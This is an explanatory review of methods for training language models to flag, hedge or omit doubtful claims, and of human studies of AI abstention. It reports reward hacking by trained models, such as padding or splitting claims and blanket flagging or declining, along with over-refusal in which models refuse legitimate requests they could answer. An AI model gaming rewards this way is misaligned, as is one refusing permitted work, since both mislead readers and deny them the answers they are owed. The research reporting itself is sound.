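On this evidence, leaving out doubtful claims did more good than flagging them. When Becker and colleagues tested UNIT-cut again with Qwen 3 4B, the result favoured omission even more. The supported share of claims in biographies rose from 36.0% to 45.1%, while the number of supported claims hardly changed (5,061 before, 5,043 after). Removing doubtful claims from the training answers therefore need not remove many true ones from the model's later output.

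But the comparison puts flagging at a disadvantage. UNIT-ref trains on the complete original answers, so the model is still trained to assert facts it hasn't learned, and then to add a list after the answer. A fairer test would train on answers that express doubt in the same sentence as the claim.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) starts from the model's own answers, as LoGU does. It deletes wrong claims from biographies. In mathematics, where each step depends on the last, it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". When tuned for caution, the method raised the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers from 51% to 87% across four subjects but cut their completeness by about half. The method samples several answers to each question, and developers can make the model more cautious by building the examples from the worst ones. A variant keeps the doubtful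 parts and labels them "Unsure", so the reader still gets a complete answer.

### A list at the end or a mark in the sentence

A list at the end has some advantages over marks in the text. The model writes it after finishing the answer, so it can consider each claim in context. The text stays easy to read, and the manager gets a list of claims to check. But the briefing still states the inspection date without qualification, and anyone who copies that sentence into a letter will omit the flag. The list is also limited to ten claims, so if a quarter of the claims in a 100-claim briefing counted as doubtful, the manager would get a general disclaimer instead.

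Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, compared a hedge inside the sentence with one placed straight after it. They asked each model 5,654 short questions, ten times each. They worked out the model's confidence from how much its answers agreed, then used a table to convert this number into a phrase. Confidence between 0.55 and 0.70, for example, became "likely", and confidence above 0.90 became "certain". They added the phrase to each answer and fine-tuned the model on the results, without needing to check which answers were true.

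The aim was faithful uncertainty. Three models started with faithfulness scores of 0.52 or 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected when wording is unrelated to confidence. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.55 and 0.59. Training with hedges inside the sentence raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79, while training with hedges after the sentence raised them to between 0.59 and 0.73. The researchers suggest that hedges inside the sentence are more natural and so easier to learn. The gains carried over to other question sets for the one model tested on them, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

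A model's statement of confidence in its own guess can read as a claim about the facts. In the main test, 54% of one model's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This meant only that the model would usually have named someone else, but a reader would take it as evidence against Michell. In the briefing, the same wording could lead the manager to delete a correct inspection date. A flag worded as "Please check this date" avoids this problem.

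Eikema and colleagues tested only short answers, nearly all with a single claim. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, had also trained models on hedges based on the models' own confidence, and found the resulting hedges well calibrated, particularly for single-claim answers. Neither study shows that the method would work on a briefing.

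### Symbols in the training text

Fine-tuning has to change a model's existing habits. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, instead puts confidence markers in the text a model first learns from. This text, called SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Its examples include working notes before the answer, called a reasoning trace, with symbols for "certain" and "uncertain". A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. Without them, the model would learn to answer every question confidently.

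The researchers asked four models about 500 subjects from the training text and sorted the traces by which symbol was more common. They then measured factual precision, here the share of claims in the answer that Wikipedia supported:

| Model size (parameters) | Mostly "certain" | Mostly "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| 600 million | 44% | 40% |
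| 13 billion, 1 billion active at a time | 50% | 41% |

A reader could learn nothing about the smallest model's precision from the symbols, but could learn something about the precision of the other three. Their answers also contained about 15% to 20% fewer facts when the trace was mostly uncertain. The difference in precision is small and applies to whole answers, so it could help a manager decide which of two briefings to check first, but not which claims to check. The symbols are also in the notes, so a reader who sees only the answer would miss them.

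The largest model often declined to describe subjects it hadn't learned about. It declined 67% of the subjects absent from SYNTH, compared with 20% of those included. OLMoE, a model with a similar number of active parameters trained on web text, declined only 7% of the absent subjects. But OLMoE's training data probably covered many of them, and 81% of its claims that could be checked against Wikipedia were right.

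### When the labels go stale

Whoever builds the examples has to decide which claims the model should flag. The right choice depends on what the model has learned, which varies between models and can change during training.

Yang and colleagues tested the difference between models by training Llama 3 8B on LoGU examples made from Mistral's errors. After fine-tuning, its factual accuracy on biographies was 46.8%, compared with 58.5% using examples from its own errors and 51.9% without fine-tuning. The preference stage raised accuracy to 69.2% with Mistral's examples and 71.4% with its own. Mistral's examples also made both accuracy measures worse on the other two test sets after the preference stage.

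Labels can go out of date during training, even when they come from the model being trained. In a common method, researchers ask a model a set of questions, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune it on the result. Suppose the model gets the footbridge's opening year wrong at first, but training on other examples helps it produce the correct answer, 1974. The footbridge example still says "I don't know", so further training teaches the model to give that response to a question it can now answer correctly.

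Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this a dynamic conflict. To see how common it was, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The model improved on 69% of the questions it had originally done badly on, although improvement doesn't always mean a right answer. They also describe a static conflict, where two very similar questions get opposite labels because the model happened to answer only one correctly. They blame the two conflicts for a large loss of correct answers after the usual training, which lowered accuracy on one set of trivia questions from 45% to 29%.

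Their remedy is to do a practice round of fine-tuning before choosing the labels. They don't use "I don't know" for questions the model improves on during that round. Of the other questions it gets wrong, they label "I don't know" the ones it was least certain about. They keep the original answers only for questions it gets right with the most certainty. This reduces both conflicts, but a practice round only predicts how the model's knowledge will change in the real one.

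Training on examples can also make a model express doubt or refuse more often than intended. After LoGU's fine-tuning stage, a model expressed uncertainty about the birth year of Aegon the Conqueror, a character in George R. R. Martin's novels, which it had previously given correctly. After the preference stage, it gave the correct year again. Becker and colleagues edited their model's training answers to remove every claim it couldn't consistently recall. The trained model refused 252 of 500 requests for biographies and stated about half as many supported claims as a model trained on the original answers. It also refused 30 of 541 requests in a test of following instructions. Most of those 30 were for creative writing, which requires few facts.

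A model may also learn to doubt little-known names instead of false claims. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of error in Llama 3 8B. Some were guesses only loosely connected to the subject, such as a random birthplace for an obscure person. Others came from a strong but misleading association, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived for years. Guesses were most common for obscure subjects, while errors from misleading associations were most common for famous ones.

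The researchers trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to guesses and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to guesses, but only 28% of those that had led to misleading associations. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals didn't separate misleading associations from facts. Training directly on misleading associations raised their refusal rate only to 33%. In the briefing, a model trained this way might flag a correct date for the Mill Lane footbridge and leave a false claim about Tower Bridge unflagged.

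Better examples can solve some of these problems. Examples built from the model's own answers can reflect its uncertainty rather than another model's, and preference pairs can penalise flags on known facts. Developers can also rebuild the examples for each new version of a model. Eikema and colleagues needed about 15 hours to generate theirs and two and a half hours to train each model on a single processor, although a large model would take much longer. Errors about famous subjects are harder to address because the model retrieves them in much the same way as facts, so Cheang and colleagues recommend checking claims against outside sources.

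*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a model in several stages to give a confidence for each claim as it reasons, and then to match that confidence to whether the claim is correct. But any fixed set of examples reflects what a model knew at one moment. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by scoring new answers as the model changes.

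## How can reinforcement learning reward a well-placed flag?

Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its group and less likely if it scores below.

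In the usual setup, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Suppose the model doesn't know when the Mill Lane footbridge last had a full inspection, and writes ten answers. Five say "I don't know", four give wrong dates, and one gives the right date by luck, so the average score is 0.1. Training makes guessing a date more likely, and it discourages the five honest answers exactly as much as the four wrong dates, because all nine score 0 and fall equally far below the average. If none of the ten is right, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

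### A score for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a third score. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and declining 0. The average for the ten footbridge answers is now −0.3, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely. If four of the dates had been right and one wrong, the average would have been 0.3, and training would have discouraged declining. The model therefore learns to decline when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones. This is the 50% threshold that applies when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains.

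In one experiment, researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let it consult retrieved documents. Under the two-valued reward, the model lost a point for anything other than a right answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

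Compared with the two-valued reward, adding the third score lowered right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. Wrong answers also fell more than right ones when the model had no documents. Across four sets of questions, it gave 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong answers, compared with 36.7% and 63.3% under the two-valued reward. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it declined to answer 84.5% of the time.

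Scoring fresh answers helped avoid the stale labels that are a problem when training on examples. Preference training (DPO) on a fixed set of answers left right answers only 6.8 points ahead of wrong ones. Refreshing the set after each round raised the lead to 28.0 points by the third round, but the lead fell to 19.0 in the fourth. Continuous scoring produced a lead of 37.2 points. The skill also transferred better. A model trained on example refusals declined 91.3% of a set of school maths problems, most of which the original model could solve, while the model trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7%.

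The score for declining sets how confident the model should be before it answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining a, the model should answer when its probability of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. When Wei and colleagues tried these scores, the model declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions. They prefer 0 because it gave the best balance of right and wrong answers. But their overall measure, right answers minus wrong ones, also scores declining as 0, so it favours that setting. With a score of 0.5, only 15.8% of answers were wrong, and a council that fears errors might accept fewer right answers in exchange.

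A reward like this teaches a model when to withhold an answer. It has no separate score for a flagged answer, so the model earns the most by asserting a date it considers 55% likely to be correct and withholding one it considers 45% likely.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A model could instead answer every question and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let v be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the stated confidence. The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between p and v, a penalty known as the Brier score:

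R = v − (p − v)² = 2pv − p².

The two forms are equal because v² = v when v is 0 or 1. At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 30%, a right answer scores 0.51 and a wrong one scores −0.09.

To find the best confidence to state, let q be the actual chance that the answer is right. The average reward is then

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on p, and it disappears when p = q, so a model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, and 0.20 if it claims certainty. An honest model earns q² on average, which grows with q, so it also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

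Without the point for a right answer, the reward would be the Brier score alone, and a model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other penalties leave this loophole open even with the point. Under a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported at 50% confidence, scores an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the loophole closes for any proper scoring rule whose penalty has an upper limit, provided a right answer earns enough.

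They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, on questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Ordinary right-or-wrong training gave 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37, and RLCR gave 62.1% with an error of 0.03. Discrimination improved less, with an AUROC of 0.50 after ordinary training, no better than guessing, and 0.69 after RLCR. Averaging the word probabilities of the ordinarily trained model's answers gave an AUROC of 0.72.

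RLCR's advantage was clearer on six other question sets, where its AUROC was 0.68, against 0.60 for word probabilities. Its calibration error on those sets was still 0.21. On unfamiliar subjects, the model's confidences in contradictory answers also tended to add up to more than 100%.

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance, who chose to highlight doubtful claims instead of deleting them, arrived at the same reward in a different way. They first tried to let the user set the confidence threshold, t. In each training prompt, they told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and they varied t at random between prompts.

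This failed. The model hardly changed how often it declined as t changed, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer is not penalized. It was also overconfident at t = 1. The researchers blame a noisy training signal. The size of the penalties may also have contributed, since a wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and 99 points at 99%.

They then had the model state a confidence and left the decision to a program, which answers at every threshold up to p and declines above it. To keep the scores within limits, they gave a right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 2t − 1, which leaves the best policy at each threshold unchanged. The average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

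p(2v − 1) + (p − p²) = 2pv − p².

The first term of the reward covers the thresholds at which the model answers, and the second covers those at which it declines. A model trained on this reward outputs one number, and each user can choose a threshold afterwards.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, another small Alibaba model, on about 17,000 maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. Their main measure starts from the ratio of right to wrong answers that a user would see:

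gain = log(ratio with the counts averaged over all thresholds ÷ ratio when the model answers everything).

An answer with a confidence of 70% appears at 70% of the thresholds. The gain is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the model's average confidence in its right answers and its average confidence in its wrong ones. A gain of 0 means the two averages are equal. The trained 4B model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. With natural logarithms, the 4B model was on average about 2.2 times as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, and GPT-5 about 1.2 times. GPT-5 solved more of the problems (68% against 38.5%), but the 4B model's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.88 against 0.71).

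*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reward to factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.166. Giving every answer a confidence of 36% would have scored about 0.23, so the model's confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones. In a comparison on five question sets, the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Fine-tuning on examples of stated confidence reduced that share to 7.3% but also lowered accuracy.

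### From answers to claims

With only one confidence score for a whole briefing, the manager wouldn't know which claims to check. Wu and colleagues therefore had the model divide its final solution into steps and tag each one with a confidence score and a short explanation of any doubt. The reader still sees the complete solution, and the interface highlights any step below the chosen confidence threshold.

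The training problems came with correct final answers but no labels for the steps. To use the same reward, the researchers had to combine the steps' confidences into one number for the final answer. They tried multiplying the confidences, which assumes that errors occur independently and that the answer is right only if every step is.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, each marked with 80% confidence. The product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If 11% of such solutions are right, the product is perfectly calibrated and the reward can't improve on it. But errors tend to cluster, so a wrong solution often has several bad steps, and 80% is too high for many of them. This overconfidence doesn't show in the product. A reader who set the highlighting threshold at 75% would see no highlights in a solution that is probably wrong.

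The alternative is to take the lowest confidence among the steps. The combined number can then be 11% only if at least one step has a confidence of 11%, and the interface will highlight that step. This encourages the model to assign its lowest confidence to the weakest step. The table shows results for both versions on BeyondAIME, along with figures for larger models that the researchers only prompted.

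| Model | Gain, whole answers | Gain, claims | AUROC, claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.62 |
| Trained with the product | 0.806 | 0.183 | 0.74 |
| Trained with the minimum | 0.683 | 0.301 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.071 | 0.019 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.207 | not reported | not reported |

The product is better for deciding whether to trust the whole answer, and the minimum is better for finding the doubtful step. Both trained versions showed a much larger gap in average confidence between right and wrong claims than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Gemini's average confidence was only about 2% higher for right claims, so a fixed threshold would be almost useless with its numbers. But Gemini ranked its claims nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.79 for the better of the two trained versions. A manager who checks the least confident claims first would therefore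 notice less difference than the confidence gaps suggest.

The researchers also tried a score that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. Their training method included a second network, called a critic, which predicts the final score while the model writes. Its prediction at the end of an answer had the highest gain, 1.202. But the critic wasn't useful for flagging steps, because its prediction fell when the model detected a contradiction rather than when it made the mistake.

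Using this method on a briefing calls for caution. The trained model is small, and even in the better version only 54% of its steps were right, compared with 89% of Gemini's. GPT-5 judged the steps, and such judges make mistakes. The researchers tested the transfer from maths to facts only for whole answers, on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The gain there was 0.411, up from 0.066 before training and close to GPT-5's 0.498. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly and its calibration error was 0.46, so it was still badly overconfident.

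A briefing also has no final answer for a model to learn from. Its claims about opening years, costs and contractors are mostly independent, so each one needs its own check. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to state their confidence when writing long factual texts, and reports that the skill carried over to new subjects and to short answers.

*Think Through Uncertainty* describes a method for long texts, called CURE, in more detail. The model reasons about a question and then lists its claims, each with a confidence. A program checks every claim against search results. Training has three stages:

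1. The model learns the format from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that answer the question, make sense on their own and match the reasoning.
2. Preference training (DPO) corrects the confidences. Both versions in a pair contain the same claims, but the better version has higher confidences on true claims and lower ones on false claims.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the claims themselves. Each true claim earns 0.4 points and each false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

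In the last stage, the reward doesn't apply to the words that state the confidence, so it can't undo the second stage. When the model is in use, a program deletes every claim with confidence below 80%, and the model writes an answer from the rest with the confidence printed beside each claim. The reader therefore never sees the most doubtful claims. A council could use the same scores to flag those claims instead of deleting them.

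With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9% in biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact. On a separate test, the answers covered a competitive share of the facts in reference lists. The scores were less useful for deciding which claims to check. Their AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on LongFact but fell from 0.69 to 0.68 in biographies. These values are below those of most published detectors, so many flags based on the scores would fall on true claims.

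### Markers and hedges

A number isn't the only possible signal. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write the marker "uncertain" while it reasons, at any point where it isn't sure of a fact. They score the response as follows:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of a right answer is p, a marked response earns 3.5p on average and an unmarked one earns 5p − 2(1 − p). The marked response scores higher when p is below 4/7, or about 57%, which is much lower than the 97.5% limit in the earlier calculation. The right scores for a marker depend on how much effort a check would take the reader and how much an error would harm them. A developer who doesn't know these has to guess them.

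Across six sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% after training, and the share of wrong answers that had a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Part of the accuracy gain probably came from formatting, since the model ended with the required answer line 58.9% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. About 71% of the trained model's answers were wrong, so even markers placed at random would mostly have been on wrong answers.

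The researchers intended the marker mainly as a signal for a program, which can respond by starting a search. A small probe reads the model's activations at the marker, and its output determines whether the search is worthwhile. In their development tests, this arrangement caught 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 15% for the untrained model.

Readers see a hedge in the text, even if they never see a marker in the model's reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence, then turned the numbers into words. The main reward is for faithful uncertainty, with smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration against the truth, and format.

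Their method, RLMF, also asks the model to predict how well it has done. Suppose a response has ten sentences, and the stated confidence is close enough to the model's measured confidence in eight of them. Its actual result is 0.8. The prediction earns

Z = 1 − (predicted result − actual result)².

A prediction of 0.9 gives a Z of 0.99, and a prediction of 0.3 gives 0.75. If a response is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z. Among these responses, training therefore most strongly reinforces those with accurate self-assessments. A less faithful response gets no bonus, even if the model accurately predicted that it would do poorly.

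On a revised version of the faithfulness score, averaged over ten sets of questions, the results were:

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning without self-assessment | RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The leading models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.61 and 0.70 with a prompt designed to help them. The self-assessment made a large difference for Qwen and a modest one for Llama. It also worsened Llama's Brier score, which measures how well confidence matches truth (lower is better), from 0.20 to 0.26, while Qwen's improved from 0.26 to 0.19. Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 23% after training on 2,000 questions chosen at random, but rose from 55% to 57% when the training questions were those on which it had rated its own hedging highest and lowest.

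One number per sentence is coarser than the manager would like, since the footbridge sentence contains both an opening year and an inspection date.

### How a model can exploit the reward

Training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, whether or not it helps the reader. The easiest way to exploit a reward for flags is to flag everything. If a right answer earned 5 points in the scheme above with or without a marker, marking every response could never lower the score. Guo and colleagues prevent this by deducting 1.5 points when a right answer has a marker, and they deduct more if the marker appears more than twice in a response.

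Faulty checking can push a model the same way. In one test, Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with a program that applied fixed rules. The trained model then declined nearly every question. Only 3.6% of its responses were wrong, but almost none were right. Fixed rules can reject a right answer because of its wording, and a model that loses points for right answers learns to avoid answering. A claim checker that labels true claims as false would similarly teach a model to over-flag.

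The opposite failure is to express no doubt at all. An early version of CURE rewarded true claims and accurate confidence together, rather than in separate stages. About 95% of the confidences then rose above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true. As the model improved, most of its claims became true, so uniformly high confidence was usually rewarded. The differences in score between responses also came mostly from the claims, which obscured the signal about confidence. Giving false claims more weight helped only a little. The AUROC stayed at about 0.62 on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce errors, compared with 0.67 for the full method. RLCR uses a joint reward successfully, but each of its responses has only one answer and one confidence.

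A model can also raise its score by adding or splitting claims. "The Mill Lane footbridge is a bridge" is true and easy to state with full confidence. The combined reward that CURE tried gives each claim up to a point for accurate confidence. If it used the same deduction of 0.6 points per claim as the main experiments, even a false claim with a confidence of zero would have earned 0.4 points. In the final version, the deduction removes the gain from adding doubtful claims, but an obvious truth still earns 0.4. CURE therefore also uses a language model to check whether the claims are relevant, independently verifiable and faithful to the reasoning. A response that falls below a set standard on any of these loses a point and earns nothing for its claims. Splitting "opened in 1974" into "opened in 1974" and "opened in the 1970s" might still pass, because both claims are relevant and easy to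 verify.

The maths reward from Wu and colleagues has a related gap. It depends only on the combined confidence, so a model that put its whole solution into one tag could earn as much as one that separated the steps carefully. When the combined confidence is the minimum across steps, adding easy steps doesn't lower the reward. Wu and colleagues prompt the model to separate its steps, but they don't reward it for dividing them usefully.

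A model may also learn to sound doubtful without flagging the claims that are actually doubtful. Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few phrases that earn rewards, and measures of faithfulness don't penalise repetition. Liu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning only to train the model's numerical confidence scores. Another model then adds hedges that suit each score and the intended reader. The faithfulness score barely changed, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human raters preferred these hedges to those from the earlier fine-tuning method of Eikema and colleagues in at least 95% of comparisons, on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit. However, raters can judge whether a hedge reads well without knowing whether the claim is doubtful.

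Some evidence suggests that the "uncertain" marker is more than a habit of style. Activations around the first marker helped predict whether the final answer would be wrong, and first markers appeared throughout the responses, not just at the end. But the reward is the same wherever the marker appears, so the model has no direct incentive to put it beside the faulty step.

Another remedy is to score the model's admission of faults separately from its answer. In 2025 Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write a "confession" after its answer, reporting where it had failed to follow its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and that reward doesn't affect the answer's score. The model therefore gains nothing by hiding a fault, and adding doubts to the answer doesn't raise its score. The method is weaker on hallucinations, as Yona and colleagues point out,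 because the model often has no internal sign of a factual error.

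## How do people decide when the model abstains?

The calculations so far give an omitted claim a score of zero, as if leaving it out had no effect on the reader. Most evaluations of selective prediction rest on a similar assumption. Researchers collect a model's answers and people's unaided answers to the same cases, then calculate a combined accuracy by using the people's answers wherever the model would decline. Nobody has worked with the model, so the figure is right only if people who learn that the model has no answer judge the case as they would have without a model.

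### Clinicians and a model that defers

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 hospital clinicians. They used the records of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, and each cause has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three separate decisions about each patient.

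Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, about half the clinicians saw the model's score for every disease. The rest saw only some of the scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others. The researchers already knew the diagnoses and used them to choose which scores to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. The table covers only the diseases on which the model was usually wrong.

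| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell 12 points when they saw the wrong predictions, and withholding those predictions recovered five of the points. Unneeded treatment returned almost to its original level, but missed treatment did not fall. When the model is wrong about a patient who has a disease, the clinician sees a low score for that disease. Clinicians missed about as many treatments when they saw the deferral message as when they saw those misleading low scores.

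Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the disease. The researchers had tried to prevent this with a knowledge check that required clinicians to select, before continuing, the statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. But someone can pick the right definition and still not apply it a few patients later. Another possible explanation is that diseases with a score on the screen came to mind more easily, so the others seemed less likely.

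Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, but only two points among those who had. Familiarity with these tools might prevent much of this increase, but the experienced group was small, and its members were older and more often physicians, so experience may not be the reason for the difference.

The evidence against the assumption has limits. The seven-point gap in accuracy between working alone and working with withheld predictions was not statistically significant, although the rise in missed treatments was. The study's main planned outcome was diagnosis, where accuracy recovered almost completely (63% alone, 62% with predictions withheld). The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not significant. Patients assessed without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with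 working alone.

### Hiding or showing the guess

In an earlier experiment, abstention made people more accurate than they were on their own. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images that a model had found too uncertain to classify. The researchers chose the images so that the model's guesses were right exactly half the time. They varied whether people saw the guess and whether they learned that the model had deferred, with 20 images for each combination. People's accuracy was as follows:

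| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The approximate figures are calculated from averages reported in the paper. People did best when they knew the model had deferred but didn't see its guess. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder because the notice signalled a difficult image, though the study did not record how long people took. The clinicians in Jabbour's study also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, but they did no better than on their own.

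One difference is that there was a single question about each photograph, while the clinicians saw only some of the model's predictions for a patient. Reading a briefing that omits a few claims is more like the clinicians' task.

The result on guesses counts against flags, which correspond to the bottom right of the table. A guess can anchor readers, pulling their judgement towards it. Seeing a guess without a warning raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. The loss was larger because people already tended to agree with the model's right guesses, so there were more people whose answers a wrong guess could change. The pull was also more than twice as strong when people were unsure of their own answer.

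A warning seems to have removed much of the harm. On images the model got wrong, people who saw only the guess were right 41.9% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. People in the other three conditions, including the one with both the guess and the notice, averaged 50.6%. In the experiment, people were about three points more accurate with announced abstention than with a flagged guess, and about two or three points more accurate with a flagged guess than with an unflagged one.

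Anchoring also occurs with text. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) had 108 people decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Some phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". People classified these correctly 76% of the time with correct suggestions from a simulated system, 69% when it abstained, and 42% with wrong suggestions. About half of those who saw suggestions for every phrase said that the suggestions had not influenced them, and readers can hardly correct for an influence they don't notice.

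These figures give a rough idea of how often guesses must be right to be worth showing. In the phrase experiment, a right suggestion gained seven points over abstention and a wrong one lost 27, so suggestions would help on average only if more than 79% of them were right. For the wildlife images without a warning, the break-even point is about 63%. In the bridge briefing, the first detector marked 28 claims, of which 16 (57%) were true. That is below both break-even points, so a manager who judged those claims by instinct might do better without seeing them.

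But the manager can consult a source. Neither experiment gave people one, whereas a flag is meant to prompt readers to check one. Anchoring is therefore mainly a danger for readers who don't check, or who check carelessly because the guess looks plausible.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied people who could look things up while judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, participants reported using an outside source for 64% of the statements. GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. The study compared two arrangements in which the computer decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, either with or without seeing the model's probability. Based on the first stage, the researchers predicted an overall accuracy of 75.1% if people saw the probability and 74.8%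 if they didn't. A second experiment found no statistically significant difference between the two arrangements.

Showing the model's doubt therefore did little good or harm. A probability near 50% doesn't favour either answer, so it gives people little to anchor on. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave the model too little weight when it was confident, mainly because they overrated their own information. Similarly, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports that a model correctly identified 90% of false news headlines, but seeing its fact checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while seeing fact checks written by humans did.

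### Announced and silent omission

In all these experiments, people still faced the question when the model abstained. For example, a clinician still had to decide whether to treat pneumonia. A silent omission leaves out the question as well as the answer, as when the briefing gives only the footbridge's opening year. An announced omission adds a sentence such as "I could not establish the date of its last full inspection."

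When a model silently drops a doubtful claim, readers don't know to look for it. Suppose it left out a claim that inspectors found corrosion in 2019. The manager would probably conclude that the bridge was sound, much as clinicians seem to have concluded that a patient didn't have the disease. The manager could then hold a false belief that the briefing never states.

If the model announces what it left out, the manager can look it up. Suppose the briefing listed all 28 doubtful claims as gaps. The manager could use 28 of the 30 checks to find the answers. If the records settled every one, the briefing would regain its 16 lost true claims and have correct information in place of the 12 errors. Checking 28 flagged claims against the same records and correcting the errors would give the same result. For an inspection date, which a clerk can find under the name of the bridge, an announced gap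 can therefore work as well as a flag, and it doesn't show anyone a guess that could anchor them.

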